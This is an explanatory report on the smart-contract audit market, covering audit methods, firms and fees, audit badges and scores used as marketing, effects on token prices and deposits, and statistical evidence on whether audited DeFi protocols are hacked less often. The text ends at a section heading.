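# Smart-contract security audits as marketing badges, and what they suggest for AI evaluation

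## What is a smart-contract audit, and who pays for it?

A smart-contract audit is an outside review of program code that holds or moves money on a blockchain. Reviewers search the code for flaws that a thief could use, and the project's programmers fix what they can. The project then usually publishes the reviewers' report, partly to reassure potential depositors. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of auditors at a handful in 2020 and more than a hundred by August 2025. No law requires an audit, the project chooses and pays its own reviewers, and thieves have robbed many audited projects. Developers of AI models now bring in outside testers on terms that are similar in some respects, so the history of this market is relevant beyond crypto.

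### The code and the money in it

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. The computers group new transactions into blocks, agree on which blocks are valid, and use cryptography to link each block to the one before it, so in practice nobody can rewrite an old entry. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, used a blockchain for payments. Later blockchains such as Ethereum also run programs.

A smart contract is a program of this kind that holds or moves assets by fixed rules. Nick Szabo, who conceived the idea in 1994, compared it to a vending machine, which takes the right coins and releases a snack without a clerk. A protocol is an online financial service, such as a lending market or an exchange, made of one or more smart contracts. Together, protocols make up decentralized finance (DeFi), in which people lend, borrow and trade without a bank or broker. The usual measure of a protocol's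 size is its total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets users have deposited in it.

A bank that discovers a software error can patch the program overnight and reverse the bad payments. A protocol can seldom do either, because its transactions are final and its code is hard to change after launch. The code is often public, so attackers can study it at leisure. In August 2021 a hacker took about $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and most of the money came back only because the hacker chose to return it. The breaches that Landsman and colleagues collected caused an average loss of more than $20 million, which fell mainly on depositors. Few depositors can read the code, so an auditor reads it for them and the protocol pays.

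### How an audit proceeds

Venus, a lending protocol, is a convenient example because many of its dealings with auditors are public. In May 2023 the audit firm OpenZeppelin reviewed its oracles, the software that feeds outside data, such as market prices, into smart contracts. A lending protocol that receives a false price may lend against collateral worth far less than it appears.

An audit begins with its scope, which is the exact files, code version and questions it covers. The scope of OpenZeppelin's *Venus Protocol Oracles Audit* (2023) was one repository at commit 78b1a41. A commit is a snapshot of the code with its own identifier, so anyone can check which version the auditors read. If a programmer later changes a line, the result is a different commit, which the audit does not cover. A scope can also be narrower than a repository. zkSecurity's *Audit of Mina's Decentralised Treasury*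 names a single directory at a single commit and lists the files reviewed.

The client helps set these limits. When Quantstamp, another audit firm, offered Venus a year of reviews in 2025, its planned topics followed the Venus team's priorities. One was flash loans, which let users borrow without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. Quantstamp also expected the code to be production quality before the auditors saw it.

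Then people read the code. Under Quantstamp's method, three auditors, including a lead, each review it independently. Sigma Prime's *Smart Contract Audit*, the firm's own account of its service, describes a line-by-line review that checks, among other things, who may call each function and whether the amounts created, destroyed and transferred add up. The review also checks for reentrancy, a classic flaw in which a contract calls an outside program before updating its own records. The outside program can call back before the update and, for instance, withdraw the same balance twice.

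Auditors use software tools as well as reading the code themselves. Static analysis tools scan the code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs it in a controlled setting. Fuzzing, a form of dynamic testing, runs a contract on many generated inputs to see whether any of them break a rule that should always hold. For some contracts, a firm also attempts formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Landsman and colleagues also include economic analysis, in which an auditor may check whether a user could profit by gaming a protocol's interest rates or collateral rules even when the code works as intended. In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues reviewed 45 reports from nine firms and found the same basic division between manual and tool-assisted work.

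The manual part has historically found most of the flaws. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) analysed 23 audits by the firm Trail of Bits, where three of the four authors worked. The audits took between one and twelve person-weeks, with a median of four, and produced 246 findings. The auditors credited only four of those to a tool, although tools may have pointed them towards others. The most common fault, at 36% of findings, was failing to check data from an untrusted source. Whether a missing check matters often depends on what the contract is for, which is information a scanner lacks.

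Newer software may shift this balance. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 37 conventional tools missed more than 80% of 516 exploitable flaws. The paper's system uses a language model to plan an audit and carry it out in steps. It scored 100% on common benchmarks and found 13 catalogued vulnerabilities that existing methods had missed.

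Each finding gets a severity rating. In the audits that Groce and colleagues studied, Trail of Bits rated a flaw "high" if it affected many users or had serious legal or financial consequences, and "informational" if it posed no immediate risk. It separately rated how difficult each flaw was to exploit. A flaw was easy to exploit if public tools for the attack existed, and hard if the attacker needed inside access or had to find another weakness first. Twenty-seven of the 246 findings were both high-severity and easy to exploit. Other firms use their own scales, so one auditor's "medium" may not match another's.

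The client then fixes the code, or declines to, and the auditors check the fixes. Quantstamp says it repeats the entire process whenever the client fixes something. In the Venus oracle audit, OpenZeppelin reviewed the code from 8 to 23 May 2023 and raised 17 issues, none of critical, high or medium severity. Venus fixed both low-severity issues. It resolved six of the other 15 notes in full and two in part, and left seven unresolved. OpenZeppelin published the report on 13 June and included all of this in the summary.

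The client often decides whether to publish an audit report. Under Quantstamp's terms, the final report goes to Venus and may become public at Venus's request. Landsman and colleagues say that most reports are published but some stay private, especially those on smaller protocols. A collection of public reports may therefore lack some of the least flattering ones.

### What the reports contain

The largest such collection belongs to the website DeFiYield, now De.Fi. By mid-2023 it held 8,749 reports by 99 firms on 7,219 protocols. The average report ran to 20 pages and listed 6.7 issues, fewer than one of them major or critical. Clients had fixed about two-thirds of the major issues before the report came out, so many protocols published an audit with a serious problem still open. Nearly three-quarters of the reports listed the checks performed, typically about two dozen. Only 8% named a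 person who had approved them, and the rest were issued in the firm's name, mostly with a legal disclaimer.

These averages hide large differences between auditors. CertiK's reports listed 12 issues on average. TechRate, which wrote about a fifth of all the reports in the archive, listed none. Simple tokens copied from a standard template may explain some of that gap, since they leave an auditor little to find. But TechRate's prices started at $250, which pays for little of an engineer's time. Firms that the rating site Boxmining placed in its top group found more than nine issues per report, against fewer than one for everybody else. Part of that difference comes from Boxmining's formula, which rewards thorough reports.

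The audits in the archive also seem to have been quick. About a third of the reports give the time taken, and roughly two-thirds of those audits took a week or less. The Trail of Bits audits took much longer, as expected for large clients with complicated code.

### The firms

All 99 firms in the archive began as technical companies, and none grew out of an accounting firm. Landsman and colleagues profile six of them, listed first below, which together audited 17% to 53% of contracts, depending on the period.

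- CertiK, of New York, was the creation of professors from Columbia and Yale and is known for formal verification.
- Hacken, based in Estonia with Ukrainian roots, also sells penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a client's systems.
- PeckShield, of Hangzhou, combines audits with tracing and monitoring of blockchain transactions.
- Halborn, of Miami, pairs code review with simulated attacks.
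- Quantstamp, of San Francisco, came out of the start-up programme Y Combinator.
- SlowMist, of Xiamen, also traces stolen funds.
- OpenZeppelin publishes a library of ready-made contract code and, by its own account| set up the industry's first professional audit group.
- Trail of Bits wrote the analysis tools Slither, Echidna and Medusa, which it uses in every review, according to Trail of Bits' *Blockchain*, its service page.

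Established financial companies have started to buy smart-contract auditors. PwC Switzerland acquired ChainSecurity in 2021 and sold it the following year. S&P Global, best known for credit ratings, agreed to buy OpenZeppelin in September 2026 to extend its risk assessment to blockchain-based products, according to PYMNTS's *S&P Acquires OpenZeppelin to Bring Risk Assessment to On-Chain Finance* (2026). The deal closed in October. OpenZeppelin's founder now reports to the president of S&P Global Ratings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenZeppelin Joins S&P Global as a Separate Business Unit* (2026).

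### Fees, and who pays them

The protocol normally pays the auditor a fixed fee that does not depend on what the auditor finds. Bug bounties and audit contests instead reward independent researchers for the flaws they report. Of the 4,108 protocols in Landsman and colleagues' sample, 46% had hired an auditor before launch.

Wei and colleagues report that an audit costs from $5,000 to more than $50,000 and takes from a few days to several months. Audit sellers publish higher figures, and they have an interest in making high prices look normal. QuillAudits' 2026 guide puts large audits by the best-known firms at $30,000 to $200,000. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing*, another seller's guide, lists the amount of code as the main factor in price and says each re-check after repairs typically adds $5,000 to $20,000.

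Actual offers are better evidence, and some protocols publish the ones they receive. In 2023 OpenZeppelin offered Venus 24 weeks of researchers' time, including checks of the repairs, for $554,400, or $23,100 a week. Spearbit, a competitor, quoted Venus $664,125 for a review of ten and a half weeks, or $63,250 a week, and described the price as discounted. The weekly rates are hard to compare because a larger team costs more per week. Quantstamp's 2025 offer was 450 hours for $130,000, about $289 an hour. At the top end, the lending protocol Compound approved a 2025 renewal worth $4 million a year to OpenZeppelin (2025). That sum covers more than code audits. OpenZeppelin counted over 40 audits and 180 reviews of governance proposals in the previous year's work.

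Small projects struggle to pay for audits, and a few schemes now help them. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that a $1 million programme for Ethereum projects began in April, covering up to 30% of the cost of an audit. Nethermind, an approved auditor in the programme, describes the money as coming from the Ethereum Foundation. According to the Ethereum Audit Subsidy Program's *Ethereum Security Subsidy Program Info Page*, however, there is no pool of capital, and the subsidy consists of discounts from the participating audit firms. If so, the programme makes audits cheaper, but the client, rather than a third party, still pays the auditor.

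### No licence and no common standard

Anyone may sell a smart-contract audit, as no licence is required. Feng et al. and Landsman et al. agree that the field has no universal standard. Public lists of known weaknesses exist, but auditors don't have to use them. About 31% of the reports in the DeFiYield archive refer to such a list or a similar guideline.

No rule separates assurance from advice, either. About half of the archived reports include recommendations to the client's programmers, and Quantstamp's offer to Venus included help with rewriting the code. This helps a client that wants safer software, but it also means that an auditor may judge a repair it helped to design. Statutory auditors of company accounts are also paid by the companies they audit, so the main difference is that they work under independence rules that restrict this double role.

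| | Statutory audit of accounts | Smart-contract audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires it | The law, for public companies | Nobody; the protocol decides |
| Who pays | The company under audit | The protocol under audit |
| What the auditor examines | Last year's financial statements | Code, usually before launch or a major update |
| Who may do the work | Licensed auditors | Anyone |
| Method | Set standards, with regulators to enforce them | Each firm's own |
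| Result | A short opinion in standard form | A list of flaws with severity ratings |
| Advice to the same client | Restricted | Common |

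## How are audits used to attract users, and does it work?

Leading audit firms have told researchers that clients use audit reports mainly to win the trust of users and investors, though the clients' programmers also want to find their own mistakes. Few users will work through a 20-page technical report, so projects advertise the audit with a badge, meaning any public display meant to reassure users, such as a logo, a score, a ranking or a link to the report. Audits seem to bring in money, but it is harder to tell whether investors are paying for better security or for the appearance of it.

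### What the badges certify

The simplest badge is an auditor's logo on the project's website, often next to the words "audited by". The logo alone doesn't show which code the firm reviewed, when, or what it found. It doesn't prove that an audit took place either, since anyone can copy an image. In May 2022 CertiK called such logos "unverifiable" and announced a replacement, the CertiK Emblem, which projects embed in their websites so that visitors can check that the badge is authentic.

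CertiK also runs a public leaderboard of crypto projects. By May 2022 it had added badges to the project profiles there, and CertiK described them as a "public symbol of trust". Most of them certify something other than an audit:

| CertiK badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | The project uses CertiK's live monitoring of its blockchain activity | Whether the code has flaws |
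| KYC ("know your customer") | The team has passed CertiK's identity check | Whether the code has flaws |
| Top 10% Security Score | The project's score is in the top tenth on CertiK's own scale | How safe the top tenth is |
| Top 10% Favorited | The project is among those that most users of the site follow | Anything about security |
| Verified Contract | The code on the blockchain matches the code that CertiK audited | Flaws that the auditors missed |

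When CertiK announced its Verified Contract badge on 27 May 2022, it acknowledged that audits do not always, "or ever, in some cases", match the code on the blockchain, because a project can change its code after the audit. The new badge deals with this basic weakness of audit badges, so CertiK had a reason to draw attention to it, but the admission also applied to CertiK's own past work.

To earn the badge, a project sends CertiK a link to its live contract, which CertiK compares with the audited version and continues to monitor. The service does not cover proxy contracts, which developers use so that they can upgrade their code. A proxy passes each request to a second contract, which the owner can replace. The badge is therefore unavailable for the contracts whose code is easiest to change.

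In a video dated 26 May 2022, CertiK warned that an audited contract has not necessarily had a good audit. It told viewers to open the report, check which contracts the firm had reviewed and see whether the client had fixed the flaws. The badge announcements include a similar reminder for users to do their own research, although a badge is most useful to people who won't do that research.

### A score for everything

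The leaderboard also gives each project a security score. CertiK's *Introducing the Skynet Trust Score!*, from June 2022, describes the leaderboard as an "at-a-glance view" of a project's health and performance. The scores now appear beside live market data from CoinGecko, a company that tracks crypto prices.

CertiK scores projects whether or not they are clients, and it says that a project's relationship with the firm does not affect the result. It still has a commercial interest in the scores, because a project with a low score is a potential customer. CertiK's *Introducing Security Scores for 10,000+ Projects* ends by inviting project owners to contact the firm for help improving their security.

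CertiK's current Skynet score runs from 0 to 100, sometimes with a letter grade such as AAA, like a credit rating. Its *Skynet Score Methodology* lists 28 indicators in six categories. Code security, the most heavily weighted category, includes a project's audit history, the severity of the findings and the share of its live code that auditors have covered. CertiK also grades its competitors, because it weights each audit partly by how reliable it considers the auditor.

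A project can also gain points by being large and popular. Its market capitalisation, the total value of its tokens in circulation, has the same "medium-high" weight label as audit coverage, and the size of its social media audience also counts. CertiK argues that a large market is harder to manipulate and that a project with an active audience is better able to communicate about security. Both points are plausible, but they have little to do with whether a thief can empty the contract. CertiK keeps the formula secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far popularity makes up for a weak audit.

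CertiK also adjusts the scores daily to fit a chosen spread, so a project's score can depend partly on how other projects are doing. CertiK acknowledges that it may not be able to assess how a project protects its secret keys, and a thief who obtains those keys may not need a flaw in the code.

Some auditors put a score in the audit report itself. Only about 3% of the reports in the DeFiYield archive have one, and the average score is above 80%.

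### Launch platforms

Many projects first sell their new tokens through a launch platform, a website that offers tokens to the public before open trading begins. One such platform, PinkSale, shows badges on each sale's page. Cyberscope, a firm that sells audits, says in its guide *how to get a pinksale audit* that the badges can help users make better investment decisions. The audit badge means somebody has reviewed the token's contract for vulnerabilities, and the KYC badge means at least one core team member has passed an identity check.

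According to PinkSale's *What is SAFU Badge?*, its SAFU badge (crypto slang for "safe") means that the developer cannot manipulate the project to hurt investors. The conditions include identity checks and a ban on the owner creating new tokens. A developer approved by PinkSale must also own the contract, but only for a minimum of seven days. The page also gives projects a name to mention to these approved developers for a better discount.

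Some platforms make an audit a condition of entry. PulseFi, a small launch platform, requires one from a partner firm for any project with a custom contract, and it awards an audit badge only if the results indicate low risk. These rules give the auditor some power over the client, but they also make a favourable result more valuable to the client, who chooses and pays the auditor.

### Which projects buy audits

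Landsman and colleagues found that technical risk was a stronger predictor than publicity of whether a protocol hired an auditor before launch, which suggests that projects don't buy audits only for show. Protocols that relied on an oracle had roughly twice the odds of hiring one, after controlling for their other characteristics. Having ten times as many Twitter followers was associated with about 12% higher odds. Protocols that had raised more outside money were also more likely to buy an audit.

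Protocols with a token listed on a crypto exchange had about 1.5 times the odds of hiring one of the three largest auditors rather than none, compared with protocols without a listing. There was no clear difference in the hiring of smaller auditors. Exchanges may prefer projects with a well-known auditor, or well-funded projects may be able to get both a listing and a well-known auditor.

Risk also influenced which auditor a protocol chose. Landsman and colleagues studied protocols launched in the six months before and after six large hacks between 2021 and 2023. After the hacks, protocols with oracles became 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose a top auditor, compared with other protocols. This could reflect concern for security, or only a wish to reassure users, who are more nervous about risky protocols.

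The US government has encouraged demand for audits. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Increasingly Exploit Vulnerabilities in Decentralized Finance Platforms to Obtain Cryptocurrency*, a public notice issued on 29 August 2022, warned investors about thefts through flaws in smart contracts. The Record's *FBI warns about cyber criminals exploiting DeFi vulnerabilities* reproduces the advice, which included making sure that a platform had undergone "one or more code audits performed by independent auditors". That description doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be, so a $250 audit would meet it.

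Landsman and colleagues used the notice to study what happens when demand for audits rises. They expected the largest effect on protocols run by a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where holders of the protocol's token vote on decisions and can press for an audit. Among protocols launched after the notice, the audit rate for DAO protocols rose by about 11 percentage points relative to other protocols, against a baseline of 42%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and several very large thefts in the same year may have alarmed the same voters.

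### What happens to prices and deposits

When a project publishes an audit report, the price of its token tends to rise. Researchers measured this for 303 audits in the DeFiYield archive, using windows that ended one, three or five days after publication. The average rise was between 2.8% and 4.6%, depending on the window. Subtracting the change in Bitcoin's price over the same days reduced the average rise to between 2.2% and 3.4%, and the three-day result was no longer statistically significant.

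The average project in this group had a market capitalisation of $395 million, so a 2.8% rise comes to about $11 million. For the median project, at $37 million, it comes to about $1 million. Most audits cost far less than that, so on these figures an audit could pay for itself even if it found nothing.

However, the sample is small and covers only projects with a traded token and usable price data, which tend to be larger and probably better than the typical audited protocol. The estimate has also fallen to about a third of its earlier size or less. Duke University's *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, gave a market-adjusted rise of about 10% over two days, based on 483 reports on 272 projects.

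Deposits rise as well. Bhambhwani and Huang (2023), in *Auditing decentralized finance*, studied 316 of the largest protocols and found that those with more or better auditors had higher TVL. Large protocols can afford more audits, so that comparison proves little by itself. But they also looked at each protocol before and after its first audit, and found that both TVL and token value increased, especially when the auditor was high-quality. TVL rose by an average of about $35 million after a first audit and $9 million after an additional one.

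In May 2022 TerraUSD, a token designed to stay at one dollar, collapsed, and total DeFi deposits fell by almost 65%. Bhambhwani and Huang found that protocols with more and better auditors had smaller losses in both deposits and token value.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* (Knechel, Maex and Park, 2025). Across 1,646 monthly observations, a token's price was about 19% higher if its protocol had received an audit in the previous three months. This estimate compares each protocol with itself in other months and removes market-wide price movements. The difference is much larger than the price rise within days of an audit's publication. A longer window gives investors more time to react, but it also leaves more time for other good news to raise the price.

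Knechel and colleagues also found no significant price increase in the three months before the audit, which is evidence against the idea that projects buy audits when they are already doing well.

### Advertising and quality

Auditors advertise too, and their fame affects what an audit is worth to a client. Knechel and colleagues grouped audits by how active the auditor was on Twitter (now X), and separately by two rough measures of audit quality. The percentages below are the increases in token price associated with a recent audit.

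| How they divided the audits | High group | Low group | Is the gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the auditor on Twitter | 30% | 4% | Yes |
| The auditor's own Twitter posts | 22% | 15% | No |
| Number of pages in the report | 29% | 11% | Yes |
| Number of items examined | 30% | 13% | No |

The gap is largest for mentions, so mentions by others seem to matter more than an auditor's own posts. Those posts more closely resemble ordinary advertising, but the gap for them could be due to chance. Mentions are harder to interpret because a firm can become well known through marketing or through good work.

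The main analysis in this research used total value locked (TVL), and token price was a secondary measure. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* concludes from all the results that advertising and audit quality each make an audit more valuable, and that audits are most valuable when an auditor offers both. The effect of quality suggests that investors care about more than publicity. But page counts and checklists are weak measures of quality, and a long report can impress someone who never reads it.

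### Is it just marketing?

An increase in price or deposits after an audit does not show that investors have been fooled. A well-informed investor would also pay more for a project after a competent audit, because the project may have fixed serious flaws that the auditor found. Paying for an audit can be a useful signal even before anyone reads the report, because careless projects have more to fear from a thorough review than careful projects do. The signal is weaker where the client can buy a cheap audit or keep an embarrassing report private.

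One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether investors respond to a report's content. The price data from the DeFiYield archive are mixed. Prices rose significantly only for reports that cited an industry guideline. They rose more for reports that a named employee had approved, but that difference could be due to chance. The number of issues in a report made no detectable difference.

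That last result is not necessarily damning, because more issues don't always mean worse code. The auditors may have looked harder, and the client may have fixed the problems before publication. The number of serious flaws still unfixed would be a better test. Investors seem to notice some features of a report, but none of the features that mattered required them to understand the findings.

Projects that had been attacked before the audit saw no significant rise in their token price. Investors may have concluded that an audit was not enough to make these projects safe, or there may have been too few such projects to detect an effect.

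In all of these studies, other news may have caused some of the price rise. Projects often get an audit around a launch, an upgrade or a fundraising campaign, and they can publish the report when it suits them. Knechel and colleagues checked for earlier price rises, but this cannot rule out the effect of other news, because a new product and its audit may come out at the same time.

The TerraUSD comparison has a different weakness. An audit of a lending protocol's code has little bearing on whether a separate dollar token will keep its value. The protocols with more auditors may have lost less because they were better run in general. This would be a selection effect, in which projects that buy audits already differ from those that do not. Or users may have trusted the more heavily audited protocols more in a panic, which would show that audits affect confidence but not that the confidence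 was justified.

Feng and colleagues interviewed DeFi users, who considered audits necessary. They said an audit helps people without technical knowledge understand possible problems, makes a project safer and shows that the team is committed to security. But some said the findings were too technical to follow, and others could not find the information they wanted because the report was too abstract or left it out.

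Most of the interviewees also thought audits were not effective enough. They complained that quality varied between firms, that no audit could cover every vulnerability, and that auditors focused too much on technical faults and too little on business logic, meaning how the service is supposed to work. These users were aware of audits' limits even though many steps of the process were unfamiliar to them. Feng and colleagues do not say how many people they interviewed, so it is unclear how common these views are.

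The interviews suggest that many users rely on the existence of an audit, or on the auditor's name, because they cannot judge the work itself. Deposits may follow a different pattern, since total value locked (TVL) measures dollars rather than the number of users. Much of the increase could come from a few large investors whose own engineers can read the reports properly. Checking whether the audits that attract money also lead to fewer exploits would be a stronger test of the marketing explanation.

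## Are audited protocols hacked less often?

There is no good evidence that audited protocols are hacked less often on average. Early figures showed a large gap in their favour, but a bigger and more careful study found no gap. That study also found signs that audits by the leading firms prevent hacks, although this result rests on doubtful assumptions. Several simpler statistics seem to contradict one another, mainly because they count different things in different populations.

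### Three figures in conflict

The oldest of these figures makes audits look very effective. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 181 attacks and accidents on the blockchains Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. Of the 563 audited protocols, 23 had suffered an attack (4.09%), compared with 33 of the 213 unaudited protocols (15.49%), so the attack rate for audited protocols was about a quarter of the rate for unaudited ones.

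*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) examines 218 thefts that the crypto news site rekt.news documented between January 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 105 (48%) hit a project with at least one earlier public audit, and those projects suffered about 55% of the $7.76 billion in losses. Beyer works for the audit firm Oak Security, so he has little reason to make audits look useless, though he also recommends wider security reviews that such firms can sell.

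Halborn examined the 100 largest DeFi hacks of 2014 to 2024 and found a much lower figure. Only 20% of the hacked protocols had been audited, and they accounted for 10.8% of the money lost. Halborn sells audits and publishes these results on a page promoting its services, so it has an interest in showing that hacks mostly hit unaudited protocols.

Zhou and colleagues' percentages come closest to measuring what a depositor wants to know, which is how likely an audited protocol is to be robbed. Beyer and Halborn instead report the share of robbed protocols that had been audited. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how common audits are among all the protocols that thieves could have attacked.

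### What "half the victims" proves

In Landsman and colleagues' sample, 46% of protocols had been audited. If audits did nothing and thieves robbed 5% of both groups, 1,000 protocols with the same proportion of audits would include 23 audited victims and 27 unaudited ones. Audited protocols would make up 46% of the victims, close to Beyer's 48%.

That doesn't mean Beyer's figure shows audits to be worthless. It would also fit a world in which audits work well and most of the likely targets have one. The relative risk is the ratio of audited to unaudited victims, divided by the ratio of audited to unaudited protocols. For Beyer's victims, the ratio is 105 to 113, or 0.93. For Halborn's, it is 20 to 80, or 0.25. The answer then depends almost entirely on the share of protocols with an audit:

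| Share of protocols with an audit | Relative risk implied by Beyer's count | Relative risk implied by Halborn's count |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 46% (as in Landsman and colleagues' sample) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 73% (as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison) | 0.35 | 0.09 |

A relative risk of 1 means that audited and unaudited protocols are equally likely to become victims, and a lower number favours audits. Beyer's count is compatible with audited protocols being almost four times as likely as unaudited ones to become victims, or about a third as likely. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 23 of the 56 victims (41%) had an audit, compared with 73% of all the protocols, so audited protocols were underrepresented among the victims. Without the 73% for comparison, these data would also have made audits look bad.

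The right base rate for Beyer's victims is hard to know. They include 24 centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' crypto. These exchanges alone lost almost $2.3 billion. Thefts that make the news also tend to involve large sums, and larger protocols are more likely to buy audits. The share of audited victims in Beyer's data rose from 50% in 2022 to 70% in 2023, then fell to 29% in 2025. Audit quality is unlikely to have changed that much, so the mix of victims probably did.

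The share of losses is even less stable, because a few thefts account for most of the money. The exchange Bybit lost $1.44 billion in February 2025, when thieves tricked the people who approved its transfers. That theft makes up a third of the losses at audited projects, and excluding it lowers those projects' share of all losses from 55% to 45%. Beyer rejects the conclusion that audits don't work, because many of the thefts exploited weaknesses that the auditors had not agreed to examine.

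Many of the older victims on Halborn's list could hardly have bought an audit, because the list goes back to 2014, long before there was much of an audit market. The list's five most attacked blockchains include Bitcoin, which suggests that some of the victims were not DeFi protocols in the usual sense. Beyer counts any earlier public audit, even of different code, so a stricter definition would produce a lower number from the same thefts.

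Zhou and colleagues' comparison avoids the base-rate problem, since it includes protocols that nobody attacked. But it doesn't show that the audits caused the difference. Their definition of an attack includes backdoors and other traps for users, whereas Beyer leaves out thefts by a project's own developers. A developer who plans to steal the deposits has little reason to pay for a thorough review. If unaudited protocols included more scams, they would have had more incidents even if no auditor had found a flaw. The data are also old, and most of today's auditors entered the market after 2020.

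### A comparison of 4,108 protocols

Landsman and colleagues tried to deal with this selection effect. Their October 2025 draft compares protocols that had hired an audit firm before launch with those that had not, among protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 4% of the protocols were hacked within six months of launch. Six months is a sensible period to study because nearly 80% of the hacks in their data happened within it. But fewer than about 200 protocols were hacked in that period, which limits the precision of every result.

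The main tests gave these answers:

| Comparison | Method | Risk of a hack | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit or none | Full sample | Odds about 36% higher with an audit | Only at the loose 10% level |
| Any audit or none | Matched pairs | Odds about 16% higher with an audit | No |
| Any audit or none | FBI notice | Too imprecise to say | No |
| Leading firm or no audit | Full sample | Odds about 45% higher with a leading firm | Yes |
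| Leading firm or lesser firm | Heckman correction | Slightly higher with a leading firm | No |
| Leading firm or lesser firm | Release of ChatGPT | Much lower with a leading firm | Yes |

When only 4% of protocols are hacked, a percentage change in the odds is nearly the same as a percentage change in the probability. A 36% increase would raise a 4% risk to about 5.4%.

In the full sample, audited protocols look worse than unaudited ones. Landsman and colleagues compare this to high-crime areas, which tend to have more police stations. About 25% of audited protocols relied on an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. Their deposits one day after launch were typically about four times as large. Audited protocols were also more likely to be lending protocols, which had roughly four times the odds of a hack.

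The full-sample result already adjusts for these features. The remaining gap could be due to other risks missing from the data, such as how much of the code is new, or to chance.

#### Matched pairs

The researchers tried to compare like with like by matching protocols. They estimated how likely each protocol was to buy an audit, given its measured features, and paired each audited protocol with an unaudited one that had been about equally likely to buy one. This produced 1,425 pairs, and the two groups had almost the same averages for features such as deposits, oracle use and funding.

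The difference in hacks between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18% lower odds of a hack with an audit to 62% higher. If the matching worked, audits may still prevent a modest share of hacks, but not the three-quarters that Zhou and colleagues' figures would suggest. The matched protocols with audits also did not have significantly smaller losses than those without.

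However, matching can only balance what the researchers measured. Two lending protocols may have the same deposits and number of followers, even though one runs an untested design and the other a copy of proven code. If the team with the untested design is more likely to hire an auditor, the matched comparison will understate the benefit of audits. It could also overstate the benefit, because careful teams may both buy audits and protect their secret keys.

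Matching excluded about 30% of the audited protocols because they had no suitable partner. The excluded protocols seem to have been larger and more complicated, since the share of audited protocols with an oracle fell from 25% to 17% after matching. The result is therefore least informative about the protocols with the most money at risk.

#### The FBI notice

Ideally, researchers would assign audits by lottery, so that audited and unaudited protocols differed only by chance. Without a lottery, they can use an instrumental variable, which is an outside event that makes some protocols more likely to get an audit but is otherwise unrelated to whether they get hacked. They estimate how much the event changed the audit rate, then check whether the hack rate changed with it.

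Landsman and colleagues used the FBI's August 2022 notice as an instrument. After the notice, the audit rate of DAO protocols rose relative to that of other protocols. The draft reports 0.047 as the p-value for this rise in its text, but as the standard error in its table. If the table is right, the rise is more certain than the text implies. Even so, the instrument is weak. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, is about 6, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

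The other condition is that the notice affected hacks only through audits. This is also questionable, because token holders alarmed by an FBI warning could have demanded safer key storage or a slower launch as well as an audit.

In any case, the result is too imprecise to be of much use, because it is compatible with audits preventing nearly all hacks and with audits making hacks far more common. It is better described as no evidence either way, though Landsman and colleagues treat it as further evidence that audits have no effect. The case for a small or absent average effect therefore rests mostly on the matched pairs.

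### How a useful audit could leave the hack rate unchanged

Auditors find many flaws, but there has been no obvious fall in hacks, perhaps partly because "audited" is such a broad label. It covers both a $250 check of a simple token and months of work by specialists. *Do We Agree on What an Audit Is?* (2026), an analysis of 160 reports from 26 leading firms, found wide differences in how auditors define the scope, rate severity and check fixes. An average across all audits could combine a real benefit from the good ones with no benefit from the rest.

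Code reviews also can't prevent some hacks. Feng and colleagues concluded that audits can detect flaws in a contract's logic and in its interactions with other protocols, but are limited in preventing certain attacks. In Beyer's data, about 32% of thefts came from stolen keys, deception and similar causes outside the protocol's own code. Including these thefts shrinks the measured effect of audits, but probably not enough to hide a large one. If audits prevented half of the remaining 68%, total hacks would fall by about a third, which is a larger drop than seems consistent with the matched pairs.

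Audits may also make a protocol a more attractive target. Deposits tend to rise after an audit, as the previous section described, and thieves have more reason to attack a protocol that holds more money. Landsman and colleagues adjust for deposits one day after launch, but not for later growth. An audit could make the code harder to break but also attract more attacks, leaving the number of successful attacks little changed. The amount stolen per dollar deposited would be a more useful measure for depositors.

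Missing data could make audits look less effective than they are. Researchers depend on public lists of hacks, which are less likely to include a theft from a tiny, unaudited protocol than one from a well-known project. Some protocols also keep their audit reports private, so a few of those counted as unaudited may have been audited.

### Do the leading firms do better?

If audit quality varies so much, the choice of auditor should matter. Landsman and colleagues therefore divided audit firms into two groups. The leading firms were the three largest by market share over the previous six months, and the rest were lesser firms. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken dominated the leading group at first, and Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist joined it later.

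Market share is a crude measure of quality, because a firm can win many clients by being good, cheap or well advertised. The list of leading firms leaves out OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits, which take on fewer and larger projects. Defining leading firms by market share appears to group these two with the cheapest auditors, so the comparison is between popular and less popular firms.

In a simple comparison, clients of leading firms had about 45% higher odds of a hack than unaudited protocols. When periods after launch were examined separately, the difference was clear only in the first 30 days, when the clients' hack rate was about half a percentage point higher. In a separate month-by-month analysis, clients of leading firms had no lower risk than unaudited protocols. But risky protocols are more likely to choose a leading firm, so these results don't show that leading firms do poor work.

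#### The Heckman correction

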